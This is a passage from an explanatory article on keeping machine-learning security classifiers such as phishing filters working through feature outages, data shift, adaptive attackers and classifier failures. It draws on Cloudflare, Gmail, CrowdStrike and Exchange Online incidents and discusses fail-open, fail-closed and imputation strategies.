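# Resilient machine learning for security: how classifiers cope with outages, missing features, changing data and adaptive attackers

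## How a security classifier works and what can go wrong with it

A security classifier is a program that sorts emails, files, logins or web requests into malicious and legitimate. Most current ones use machine learning. Engineers collect past items labeled as malicious or legitimate, a training algorithm fits a model to those examples, and the model then scores new items. This works well as long as the new items resemble the old ones and the software around the model keeps running.

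The conditions a security classifier depends on do not hold for long. Services that supply it with information go down, the mix of traffic changes, and attackers alter what they send to evade it. Resilience is a deployed classifier's ability to keep protecting almost as well when its inputs, data or attackers change, and to recover from any loss. Resilient machine learning is the set of engineering and training methods meant to achieve this.

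### One message through a phishing filter

Take an invented filter that scores a million emails a day, 1% of them phishing: messages that impersonate somebody trustworthy to obtain passwords, money or access. (All numbers for this filter are illustrations.) A message comes in that looks like a supplier's invoice, with a link for payment. The raw data are the headers, the text and the link. The filter first turns these into features, each of which is one measured property of the message:

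- the age of the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @), from a registration lookup
- the reputation of the link, from a database of web addresses that have appeared in attacks
- whether the sender is new to this recipient, from a stored history of the recipient's mail
- a score for the text, from a separate model that rates the wording

Only the text score depends on the message alone, and it still needs a second model to be running. The classifier also has little time to gather its inputs. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of phishing websites with detectors tested on it, left domain age out of its models because fetching it would add too much delay to a check that should finish within a few hundred milliseconds. An email filter can wait somewhat longer than a browser, but not indefinitely, so a lookup that hangs has in practice failed.

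The model combines the four features into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the message is phishing. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.2. Messages that score above it go to quarantine, and the rest go to the inbox.

Commercial filters have many more steps, in roughly this order. According to Microsoft's guide, Defender for Office 365 first checks the reputation of the sending address and domain, then considers sender authentication and each user's usual correspondents, and then applies models to headers, text and links. After delivery, it checks links again when someone clicks them and withdraws messages that turn out to be malicious. In a benchmark of its own product, Microsoft (2026) calls these detections after delivery an increasingly critical backstop.

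Late catches are necessary because the label, or correct answer, for a message may come days afterwards, when a recipient reports it or an analyst investigates. It may never come if the recipient deletes the message or falls for it without noticing. Dan Shiebler, then head of machine learning at Abnormal Security, a company that detects attacks on email and online accounts, described a typical case in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Overcoming Adversaries with A.I. for Cybersecurity* (2023). An attacker buys a domain and sends 100 messages that link to it. The system recognises 90 of them because they look unlike the recipients' normal mail. The other 10 get through because they go to people whose normal mail always looks odd. The system can tell from the 90 it caught that the domain is bad, and it then has to go back for the other 10.

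It can take a long time to confirm whether a file is malware. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, attribute the delay to queues for sandboxes (isolated machines that run a suspicious file to see what it does) and a shortage of human analysts. An operator therefore rarely knows a classifier's current error rate. The most common methods for detecting change track that rate, so *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) considers them of limited use against malware.

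### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Recall is the share of malicious items that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, here 1%. Suppose the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. One day's mail then divides as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
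|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

The filter raises about as many false alarms (9,900) as there are phishing messages in the whole day's mail (10,000). Of the 18,900 messages in quarantine, only 48% are phishing. The cause is simply that the 1% applies to a pile of legitimate mail 99 times as large as the pile of phishing. The share of flagged items that are really malicious goes by the name of precision, and with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b it works out as

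precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the filter could raise at most 1,000 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

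Dalton and colleagues found the same effect when they compared four website detectors, each set to catch 90% of phishing pages. Precision was between 90% and 97% on a test set that was 24% phishing, but between 22% and 54% at a base rate of 1%. The detectors themselves were no worse at the lower base rate. The formula implies that the best of them wrongly flagged about 0.75% of legitimate pages in both cases. The developers of several earlier phishing detectors used test sets that were half phishing, so their precision figures are close to useless for predicting what a user would experience. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events like these, but warns that precision misleads when the test data contain too many malicious items.

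Good commercial email filters do much better than the example filter. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent the same stream of mail to eleven products over 16 days in May 2026. Nine flagged none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, and each of those nine caught more than 99.5% of the phishing. However, vendors could keep their results private, and did so for half of the products in the test. The sample of legitimate messages is also small for measuring such a low error rate. Zero errors in 1,177 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.25%, which in the example filter would mean some 2,500 false alarms a day.

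False alarms also weaken protection. In SuperDataScience's interview, Shiebler called a missed serious attack the worst single error but considered a high rate of false positives equally bad. Customers whose ordinary business mail keeps disappearing will override the filter, which then lets real attacks through.

### Three stresses on a deployed classifier

Shiebler sorted what goes wrong after deployment into acute failures, changes in the data, and attackers who adapt.

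Acute failures are common software accidents, such as a service outage, a bad code release or data deleted by mistake. In a classifier, the usual result is a feature outage, a period when a feature is missing, stale or replaced by a default value for many items at once. In the example filter, if the registration lookup fails, domain age is missing from every message. Such failures can also spread between models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that models often took other models' outputs as their inputs. When one model let invalid data through, the models downstream ran outside the range they were built for and behaved in undefined ways. The example filter has this weakness too, since its text score is another model's output.

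Changes in the data can come from ordinary business. Abnormal Security once took on a customer, a church, that regularly received messages from strangers abroad offering to donate $5,000 or $10,000. These genuine offers shared many attributes with the "Nigerian prince" scam, including the unknown sender and the offer of money, and the false alarms became unmanageable for the church's security team. This was a benign shift, meaning that nobody had caused it to defeat the classifier.

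Adaptive attackers set security apart, and Shiebler described their pressure as constant, with changes every week and every day. In one recent case described by Răileanu and Luca, an attacker sent a phishing message through Jira, a ticketing service that many companies use. The message carried valid authentication from Jira's maker, Atlassian, and the lure was in the text of a ticket. In another case, the attacker wrote from what was probably a hijacked Microsoft 365 business account and put the link in an attached Word document. In the example filter, domain age would probably make both messages look safer, and a link check that covers only the body of the email would miss the link in the second.

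Both are instances of evasion, which means changing a malicious item so that a trained classifier lets it through. Poisoning means supplying data that corrupts a classifier when it is next trained, for instance by getting phishing messages labelled "legitimate" into the training set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion, which happens at deployment, from poisoning, which happens during training.

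### What resilience adds to accuracy

A test set is usually a sample of past items with every feature present, so accuracy on it shows how well a classifier works when nothing has gone wrong. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy and resilience separately. Accuracy is closeness to the true values, while a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events and changes, or else "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". In an interview for SuperDataScience, *Resilient Machine Learning* (2022), Shiebler asked how a model can keep making good predictions when the service that supplies its features is down.

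The two qualities can conflict. Suppose filter A has a recall of 95% on normal days and 40% when the domain lookup is down, while filter B has 93% and 85%. If the lookup fails on one day in a hundred, A still has the better average, 94.5% against 92.9%, and an operator who compares only averages will choose it. But on the bad day, A lets through 6,000 phishing messages and B lets through 1,500. B is the better choice if one terrible day does more harm than the same number of misses spread over months. It is also better if attackers can detect or cause the outage, because they will then send more messages on the day when the filter is weakest, which the average doesn't take into account.

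### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now sees. When it develops over time, people call it drift. Write X for the features of an item and Y for its label. P(X) is then how common each combination of features is, P(Y) is the base rate, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an item with those features is malicious. Alam and colleagues give the standard definitions:

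- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(X). The filter takes on a recruitment agency, which hears from strangers all day. Many more messages now come from new senders, but any given combination of features is as suspicious as it was before.
- **Label shift** is a change in P(Y). Phishing rises from 1% of mail to 3%.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X). Attackers move from freshly bought domains to hijacked old ones, and an old domain stops being a sign of safety.

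A model that learned P(Y|X) correctly stays correct under pure covariate shift, and the only danger is that it must now classify many items of a kind that was rare in its training data. Concept shift makes the model wrong however well it was fitted.

Real shifts seldom involve only one of these effects. If phishing triples while each phishing message looks the same as before, P(Y|X) changes too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given message is phishing roughly triple, so a message that had a 50% chance of being phishing now has about a 75% chance. Alam and colleagues note that the three effects are hard to separate in a finite sample, and that security researchers commonly call all of them "concept drift". Which kind of shift occurs also depends on the model's features. The church's mail was concept shift for a model with no information about what each recipient normally receives, and Shiebler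 advised adding features that provide this information.

### Why an outage is also a shift

A broken lookup can affect a model in the same way as concept shift. Suppose that on a normal day 5,000 messages come from domains registered that day, and 4,000 of them are phishing. A domain age of zero then means an 80% chance of phishing, and the model learns to weight it heavily. One night the lookup fails, and the software records a default age of zero for every message. Now a million messages have an age of zero, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, are phishing. P(Y|X) has changed overnight because zero no longer means "registered today", although no sender did anything new. A partial failure does nearly as much damage. If one lookup in five fails at random, the chance of phishing at age zero drops from 80% to about 2.5%.

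The model still treats a zero as it did in training. In its training data, 40% of phishing messages had a domain age of zero, compared with 0.1% of legitimate ones. If the model treats its features as independent evidence, a zero therefore multiplies the odds of phishing by 400. A harmless message whose other features put the risk at 1 in 400 now scores about 50%, far above the threshold, and the quarantine fills with ordinary mail. If the engineers had chosen ten years as the default instead of zero, phishing from new domains would slip through with no obvious sign of a problem.

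Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, analyzed the general case, starting from medical records. At one healthcare provider, 40.5% of adults who took a COVID-19 test had a vaccination on file, in a region where at least three quarters of adults had received a dose. A "no" in the record often meant that nobody had recorded the vaccination. Zhou and colleagues proved that when missing values look like real zeros, a change in how often values go missing can change which predictor is best. In one of their examples, two features carry the same signal, but during training the first is almost always missing and the second almost always present, so the best linear model puts all its weight on the second. If the second feature then becomes the one that is almost always missing, and the first almost always present, the model does no better than guessing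 the average.

Their analysis also suggests adding a feature that records whether the value is missing. With it, "age zero, lookup succeeded" still means an 80% chance of phishing, "lookup failed" has a separate meaning, and the outage becomes only covariate shift. The proof requires that failures occur at random or depend only on features that are always available. Lookups that fail more often for attackers' domains than for other domains can break that condition. The extra feature is also little help to a model whose training data contained no failed lookups, which is why Shiebler's recipe includes training on copies of the data with the features removed.

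## What a system should do when the classifier itself fails

A missing feature leaves a classifier with poorer evidence, but sometimes the classifier itself fails and returns no score, or a score unrelated to the item. The surrounding software still has to handle the email or request, and how it does so often depends on error-handling code that somebody wrote years earlier without this case in mind.

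The operators' reports describe four incidents between 2024 and 2026 in enough detail to follow step by step. At Cloudflare and Gmail, the systems that score web traffic and email malfunctioned. At CrowdStrike and Microsoft, the fault was in detection content or rules rather than a learned model, but these cases are still relevant because companies deploy rules and models in much the same hurried way.

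### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic between visitors and websites. It estimates that about a fifth of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). One of its products is a learned model that gives every request a bot score, and website owners write rules that block requests with bot-like scores. The model reads its list of features from a file. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes and the network copies it to every machine, so the model can keep up with new bots.

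On November 18, as Cloudflare's chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, engineers changed the access permissions on that database. The query asked for the columns of a table without saying which database the table was in. Under the new permissions it found the same table in a second place, returned duplicate rows, and more than doubled the file. The software that runs the model sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, so there seemed to be plenty of room, but the bad file went over the limit. (Prince doesn't explain how a rough doubling took 60 features past 200.)

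Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy compared the file with the limit but had no code to handle a file that was too big, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the old proxy whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked people as well, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

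Staff first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. It did so because the permission change was reaching the database machines gradually, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and there had recently been a series of very large floods of hostile traffic. Engineers spent the first hour and a half working on a storage service that was failing only because the proxy was. Three hours after the first errors, they had stopped producing new files, queued an old one and restarted the proxy. Most traffic then recovered, and the remaining services followed over the next two and a half hours.

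The same incident cut off Cloudflare's email filter from a source of reputation data on internet addresses, a feature outage much like the one in the example filter. Spam detection became less accurate, and some checks for newly registered domains didn't trigger. Prince reported no critical effect on customers.

### Gmail, January 2026

On January 24, 2026, a component that analyzes incoming Gmail messages failed briefly. Other parts of the system retried their requests, as designed. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), the retries overwhelmed several systems, and spam checking failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes.

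Retries can keep an overload going long after its cause has gone. Suppose the example filter receives 12 messages a second and can score 20, and the mail server tries each message up to four times. Scoring stops for a few minutes, so the server sends 48 requests a second and a queue builds up. When scoring resumes, the queue is so long that every answer arrives after the server has timed out. The server treats each late answer as a failure and retries, so the load stays at 48. Even a single retry per message would make it 24, which is still more than the filter can score. The queue clears only if the server stops retrying or the filter skips requests that have already timed out.

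Google's engineers cut the number of retries and limited their rate. They also added capacity and switched off some functions, including one kind of message analysis. Google's list of longer-term repairs included passing deadlines down the chain of services, so that each service can drop work that is already too late.

Meanwhile Gmail delivered mail that it had not fully checked. A banner warned users that "Gmail hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software". Some messages arrived up to ten minutes late. Google reported that no mail was lost but didn't say how much phishing reached people, so it's hard for outsiders to judge whether delivering the mail was the right decision.

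### CrowdStrike, July 2024, and Exchange Online, February 2026

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a programming error can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, the company sends out files of matching rules written by its engineers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls these rules "separate and distinct" from its machine learning models.

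In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values provided only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed for five months because during that time every rule of this type, and all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never read that field. On July 19 the company sent out a rule that required a specific value there. The software read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed. Withdrawing the file could not by itself restore machines that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

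A less dramatic but longer fault at Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, quarantined legitimate mail from February 5 to February 12. Microsoft's service alert, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes the fault to an updated rule about web addresses in messages, which was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, from IBTimes UK, reports that the fault affected both incoming and outgoing mail. Microsoft eventually released the messages, but a payment request that arrives a week late may have missed its deadline. Going by the alert, the rule ran without a crash or a malformed file but gave wrong answers, so there was no error for error handling to catch.

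### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

When a component fails, a system can fail stale by using the last good version, fail open by letting items through unchecked, or fail closed by blocking them.

Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed, because visitors who got an error page couldn't reach the site. The old proxy's score of zero had the same effect for customers who blocked bots, although nobody seems to have chosen it for that purpose. A default value is in effect a failure policy, since the same fault would have let every bot in if the old proxy had filled in a score typical of humans. Gmail failed open with a warning. CrowdStrike's customers fared worse than they would have under any of the deliberate options, because they lost both the protection and the use of their computers.

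After the November outage and another in December, Cloudflare reviewed how its products fail. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan for this work, concluded that the bot module's failure should not have stopped traffic. The proxy could have fallen back on tested default settings or let requests through with a passable classification. Cloudflare finished the work in 2026. By its account, a system now uses the last known good configuration if it can, and otherwise fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service for that product. The bot classifier would now reject an unreadable file and keep the old one, and if the old one were missing too, it would let traffic through.

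For other products, failing closed is clearly right. Cloudflare Access controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, so failing open could let in people who hadn't been authenticated. During the November outage nearly all new logins failed, but nobody got in without authentication, and people who had already logged in could carry on.

Failing stale works well when the newest version is the problem and the previous one is still on the machine. It would not have helped Gmail, where the checking systems had run out of capacity. It also would not have started automatically at Exchange Online, because the faulty rule loaded without an error. An old version also misses the newest attacks, which hardly matters when it is ten minutes old but matters more the longer the repair takes.

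### Containing a bad update

It is best to stop a bad file before any machine uses it. A check that every feature name occurs only once would have rejected Cloudflare's file. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check the files it generates as strictly as files from users. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the rule that caused the crashes because it relied on the same definition with 21 fields. A useful check has to compare a file with what the running software provides. CrowdStrike's repairs include such a comparison, along with tests that require a real value in each field in turn.

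A system also needs a sensible response when an input fails a check. Cloudflare's new proxy detected that the file was too large and crashed because its code specified no other response. A company programming rule now bans the coding shortcut that caused the crash, and AI reviewers check all of the company's code for violations.

Staged rollout limits the damage from faults that get past the checks. The operator releases an update to a small group, watches for problems, and then moves to larger groups. Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its own employees and then free customers. But configuration changes, including updates to the bot classifier's feature file, reached the whole network within seconds. The feature file has to keep up with bots, which change quickly. After the outages, Cloudflare decided that such speed is rarely necessary. It now releases most internal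 configuration changes in stages, and the system automatically restores the previous version if the measurements a team has chosen look bad.

How large the first stage must be depends on the fault. CrowdStrike's file crashed a machine the next time Windows reported activity on one of the channels concerned, so a handful of computers would probably have revealed it. A rule that merely flags too much is harder to spot. Suppose an update raises the example filter's false positive rate from 1% to 5%, and the operator tries it on 1% of the mail for ten minutes. That is 69 messages, of which the filter would normally flag one or two and now flags about four. The difference is too small to act on. With 5% of the mail for an hour there are about 2,080 messages, and the filter flags around 120 instead of 40. An operator who wants to catch a fault like the one at Exchange Online therefore has to wait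 longer, and attackers have that much more time before the new rule protects everyone. CrowdStrike now watches for jumps in false positives as well as crashes at each stage, and lets customers decide when to take its rule updates. (Rolling back a retrained model has complications of its own, because somebody may have tampered with its training data.)

A kill switch, which disables a component, is invaluable when something is clearly misbehaving, but it changes every machine at once. Prince's list of repairs after the November outage included more kill switches. Seventeen days later, a kill switch caused another outage. Cloudflare was enlarging the part of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). That change was urgent, but it was going out in stages. An internal test tool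 couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned off its rules with a kill switch, which bypassed the stages even though this step wasn't urgent. Nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs other rules. The old proxy skipped the rule correctly and then looked for its results, which didn't exist. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

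Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still argues for kill switches, because systems will always end up behaving unexpectedly and engineers then need as many controls as they can get. That seems right, as long as engineers test the switch on every kind of component it can turn off and can reach it when they need it. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security tools kept staff from reaching systems they needed to repair. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using such emergency routes in April 2026.

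Load shedding is for a system that works but has too much to do, and it means deliberately dropping some work so that the rest gets done. Google plans to choose what to drop according to how critical each task is. Suppose the example filter can score only three quarters of its mail. A fifth of the mail comes from new senders, and 4% of that is phishing, compared with 0.25% of the mail from known senders. If the filter skips messages at random, 250,000 messages a day go unchecked, including 2,500 phishing messages. Skipping the same number from known senders only would reduce the unchecked phishing messages to 625.

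### The cost of failing open and failing closed

Sometimes there is no good version to fall back on, and the system has to fail open or closed. Let p be the share of items that are malicious, m the cost of a missed attack, and b the cost of a blocked legitimate item. Failing open lets every malicious item through, at an average cost of p·m per item. Failing closed blocks every legitimate item, at an average cost of (1 − p)·b. Failing open is therefore cheaper when

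p·m < (1 − p)·b, or equivalently p < b / (b + m).

Suppose a missed phishing message does 50 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate one, so that m = 50 and b = 1. The better choice then changes from failing open to failing closed at p = 1/51, or about 1.96%. The example filter should fail open when phishing makes up its usual 1% of mail and fail closed when it makes up 2%. The options compare as follows over a whole day's mail, with harm measured in blocked legitimate messages.

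| | 1% phishing | 2% phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fail closed | 990,000 | 980,000 |
| Fail stale (recall 85%, false positive rate 1%) | 84,900 | 159,800 |
| Working normally (recall 90%, false positive rate 1%) | 59,900 | 109,800 |

The table strongly supports Cloudflare's preference for failing stale. When phishing is 1% of the total, an old version of the filter with a 1% false positive rate is better than failing open with no filter, even if it catches only 2% of the phishing.

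The choice between failing open and failing closed is much less certain, because few operators can say what m is. At 1% phishing, failing closed is better only if a missed phishing message is worse than 99 blocked legitimate ones. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the answer may differ between a bank and a newspaper. In December 2025, Cloudflare expected to let customers choose for some of its services, which is sensible if the harms differ this much between customers.

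b also varies with how long mail is delayed and how much of it is blocked. A ten-minute delay does the recipient very little harm, but a week in quarantine can lose them a contract. Blocking all of a company's mail for a day is worse than many small annoyances added together, because work that depends on email stops. This favors failing closed for a short time and reconsidering if the repair takes too long.

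### When attackers notice the outage

The p in the rule is the share of malicious items during the outage, and attackers can change it. With 990,000 legitimate messages a day, the example filter should switch from failing open to failing closed when the number of phishing messages passes 19,800, about twice the usual 10,000. So attackers who notice the outage and double their output make failing closed the better choice. The operator would have trouble noticing the change, because total mail would grow by only about 1%, well within ordinary variation, and the classifier that normally counts phishing messages is down.

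Attackers can notice some outages easily. During Cloudflare's November failure, several prominent websites stayed online by routing their traffic around Cloudflare and its filters, in effect making a system that had failed closed fail open. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, told Krebs on Security that this exposure lasted about eight hours, longer than the outage itself. Anyone could see from a site's public address records that it had left Cloudflare, and Turner expected criminal groups to respond with new attacks. One company he was working with had a huge increase in logged activity but had not yet worked out how much of it was malicious, so his view is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of attacks.

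The evidence of how quickly attackers can react is firmer. Microsoft 365 had a large outage on November 12, 2026, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces to gateway servers that stopped responding under load. Phishing emails about the outage were circulating the next day, warning that delayed messages would soon be deleted (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Says Phishing Emails Exploit a Real Microsoft 365 Outage*, 2026). *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a campaign against organizations in several sectors worldwide. These attackers exploited people's worry about lost mail, not a gap in filtering, but they had organized a campaign around the outage within about a day. An outage of a few hours may well be over before most attackers can use it.

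Attackers who can overload a mail filter can exploit either policy. If they learn that the filter fails open under load, they have a reason to overload it so that phishing messages get through. If it fails closed, the same overload stops the company's mail. This is a good reason to treat limits on retries and incoming traffic as part of the defense.

### Between open and closed

Email, unlike most web traffic, can wait, so the example filter could hold all mail until scoring works again. It would then make its usual errors, with a total harm of 59,900 for the day, and every legitimate message would be late. Holding mail is better than failing open if a delay does less than about 44% of the harm of a blocked message, which is very likely for an hour-long outage. The backlog then needs careful handling. With 12 messages arriving each second and capacity for 20, an hour's worth of held mail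 takes another hour and a half to clear. When Cloudflare restored its service in November, the rush of delayed logins overwhelmed its customer dashboard a second time.

An email provider that can withdraw messages after delivery, as Microsoft can, could fail open, scan the backlog once the filter recovers, and remove any malicious messages it finds. This limits the harm to people who click before the messages are removed. But a website can't take back a malicious request that has already reached its database.

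Delivering messages with a warning, as Gmail did, reduces m by making some recipients more careful. If the warning stops one in five of the people who would have fallen for a phishing message, it reduces the harm from failing open in the example from 500,000 to 400,000. The warnings are worthwhile if the nuisance of each one is less than a tenth of the harm of a blocked message. But nobody has reported how many Gmail users heeded them. The banner gave users little information, since at a base rate of 1%, 99 of every 100 messages with such a warning are harmless.

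The system can make better use of the available information by treating risky items more strictly. In the earlier example, 4% of mail from new senders is phishing, compared with 0.25% from known senders. Failing closed is better than failing open when more than 1.96% of mail is phishing, so the filter should block mail from new senders and deliver the rest. The total loss is then 292,000, made up of 192,000 for blocked legitimate messages and 100,000 for delivered phishing, compared with 500,000 for failing open and 990,000 for failing closed. Holding mail from new senders instead of blocking it would probably reduce the loss further.

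This policy also stands up better to attackers who notice the outage. The filter won't deliver phishing from new senders, however much they send. Delivering mail from known senders would become the wrong choice only if attackers sent about 16,000 phishing messages a day from addresses the recipients already deal with, eight times the usual number. To do that, they would have to hijack or convincingly imitate many more accounts. The policy needs only one working feature, the stored history of who has written to whom. If the link and text checks are still running, the filter can do better by computing a score from all the features that remain.

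## Scoring an item when some features are missing

When the registration lookup times out, the example filter still has its record of who writes to whom, its link database and its text score. The classifier still works, but the software has to give it some value for domain age, and the value chosen can determine whether the message is delivered.

This example uses a simplified filter with two yes-or-no features. Its weights are also invented, and they don't match the earlier daily totals. The score s starts at −4. The filter adds 3 if the sender's domain is less than a month old and 1.5 if the sender has never written to this recipient before. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns the score into a probability. A first message from a new client at a long-established domain scores −2.5, which is a 7.6% chance of phishing, and the filter delivers it.

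If the lookup fails and the software records an age of zero, the sum becomes 0.5 and the score 62%, so the filter blocks the client's message even at a threshold of 50%. At the earlier threshold of 20%, it would also quarantine mail from known senders, whose score rises from 1.8% to 27%. A default of ten years would be right for this client but, like Cloudflare's bot score of zero, it applies the same guess to everybody. A stranger whose domain is an hour old would then score 7.6% instead of 62%.

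### Averaging over the possible values

Without the domain's age, the best available estimate is an average. The filter scores the message once for each age the domain could have, and weights each score by how common that age is among messages that are otherwise alike. With x_o for the observed features and x_m for the missing ones,

P(y | x_o) = Σ P(y | x_o, x_m) · P(x_m | x_o),

where the sum runs over every possible value of x_m. Statisticians call this marginalization. If 5% of mail from first-time senders comes from new domains, the client's score is 0.95 × 7.6% + 0.05 × 62%, or about 10%, and the message gets through. The weights have to come from similar mail. If new domains account for only 1% of all mail, using that figure would give 8%, which is too low because strangers use new domains more often than regular correspondents do.

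Averaging can't recover the missing evidence, so every first-time sender now scores 10%, including the one with the hour-old domain. The filter avoids many false alarms but misses the phishing that only domain age would have revealed. If the operator lowers the threshold below 10% to catch it, the filter quarantines every first-time sender. *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (2019) found a similar problem with linear models that predict a quantity. Models that minimize the average squared error make large errors when the missing value is unusual. In a mail stream that is 99% legitimate, unusual values tend to come from attackers.

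The average can also take a lot of computation. Each missing yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases to score, so a message with 20 missing has more than a million. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) proved that computing the exact average is NP-hard even for a logistic classifier combined with a naive Bayes model of the data, which assumes that features are independent of each other within each class. Both models are fast to use separately, but any method that always computes their exact average correctly almost certainly takes impractically long on some inputs.

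An approximate answer is good enough for a filter. It could draw 100 domain ages from past messages of the same kind, score the message with each and take the mean. In the example, the result would be within about 2.3 percentage points of the exact average 19 times out of 20. However, the filter would have to score each message 100 times when the system may already be in trouble.

Many naive Bayes models make exactly the same predictions as a given logistic classifier when every feature is present, but can differ when some are missing. Khosravi and colleagues' method picks the one that best fits past data and uses it to average over the missing features quickly. On a set of DNA sequences with 60% of the features removed at random, the method reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.6, against 66.2 for filling in averages. It did better than simple filling-in in every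 test except one, a census data set with 80% of the features removed, where it scored 73.5 and filling in each feature's minimum value scored 76.0.

For every version of averaging, an operator has to estimate the missing feature's distribution from past records, which may have gaps of their own. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026), standard methods can do this reliably if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value, given everything else in the record. If lookups fail mostly for new domains, the records without gaps contain too few new domains, and the averaged score comes out too low.

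### Filling in one value

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate and then scores the item as usual. The simplest estimate is the feature's average. In the example, this adds 5% of the weight for a new domain, or 0.15, and gives a score of 8.7%, compared with 10% from averaging the scores. The results differ because the logistic function is curved, and the gap grows when the missing value is more uncertain. If 30% of first-time senders used new domains, averaging the scores would give 24% and filling in the average would give 17%, which are on opposite sides of a 20% threshold.

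Filling in a missing feature with its most likely value can make most predictions wrong. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) gives an example in which the missing feature can be 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Of the items with a 2, 80% are positive, but 90% of those with a 1 or a 3 are negative. A system that fills in 2 predicts "positive" and is right 38% of the time, while one that weighs all three values by their probabilities predicts "negative" and is right 62% of the time.

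More sophisticated imputation predicts the missing value from the other features. This works well when those features nearly determine it, as Saar-Tsechansky and Provost found, and poorly when they don't. The age of a domain, for example, is hard to guess from the wording of an email. Missing values in industrial control data are easier to fill in. *Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Data with SVM and Random Forests* (2019) used a data set in which 40% of the values were missing because devices on the network report a value only when another device asks for it. Interpolating between the readings did not make the detectors less accurate, presumably because the readings change little from one poll to the next. A live detector would have to wait for the next reading to interpolate, or reuse the last one.

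### Default branches in decision trees

A decision tree classifies an item through a series of questions, such as whether the domain is new, and each answer leads down a different branch. Many security classifiers add up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. Some tree programs need no imputation. For example, when a question depends on a missing value, an older program called C4.5 sends the item down every branch from that question and averages the results, weighting each branch by how many training examples went down it.

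Chen and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method that needs less computation in *XGBoost*, a widely used program for building such trees. At each question, the program learns a default branch for items whose value is missing. It tries sending all of these items down one branch, then all of them down the other, and keeps whichever choice separates the training examples better.

Suppose 100 training messages reach the question about new domains, and the trees built so far give each a 50% chance of being phishing. Of 20 messages from new domains, 16 are phishing. Of 70 from old domains, 7 are. The lookup failed for the remaining 10, and 6 of those are phishing. For each branch the program computes

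G² / (H + λ).

G is the sum, over the messages in the branch, of the predicted probability p minus the true label (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate). H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the same messages, and λ is a constant, here 1, that reduces the influence of small groups. The two branches add up to 48.1 if the ten failed lookups go with the new domains, and to 40.7 if they go with the old ones. The first total is higher, so the program learns to treat a missing age as a new domain. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but during an outage it sends every message down the new-domain branch, just as a default age of zero would.

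If the lookup never failed in the training data, both arrangements score the same, so the program can't learn which is better. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, its boosted trees then send missing values to whichever branch received more training examples. For domain age that will usually be the old-domain branch, so the filter would fail open on this feature, and operators who don't know the rule may not find out until the first outage.

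### When the absence is itself evidence

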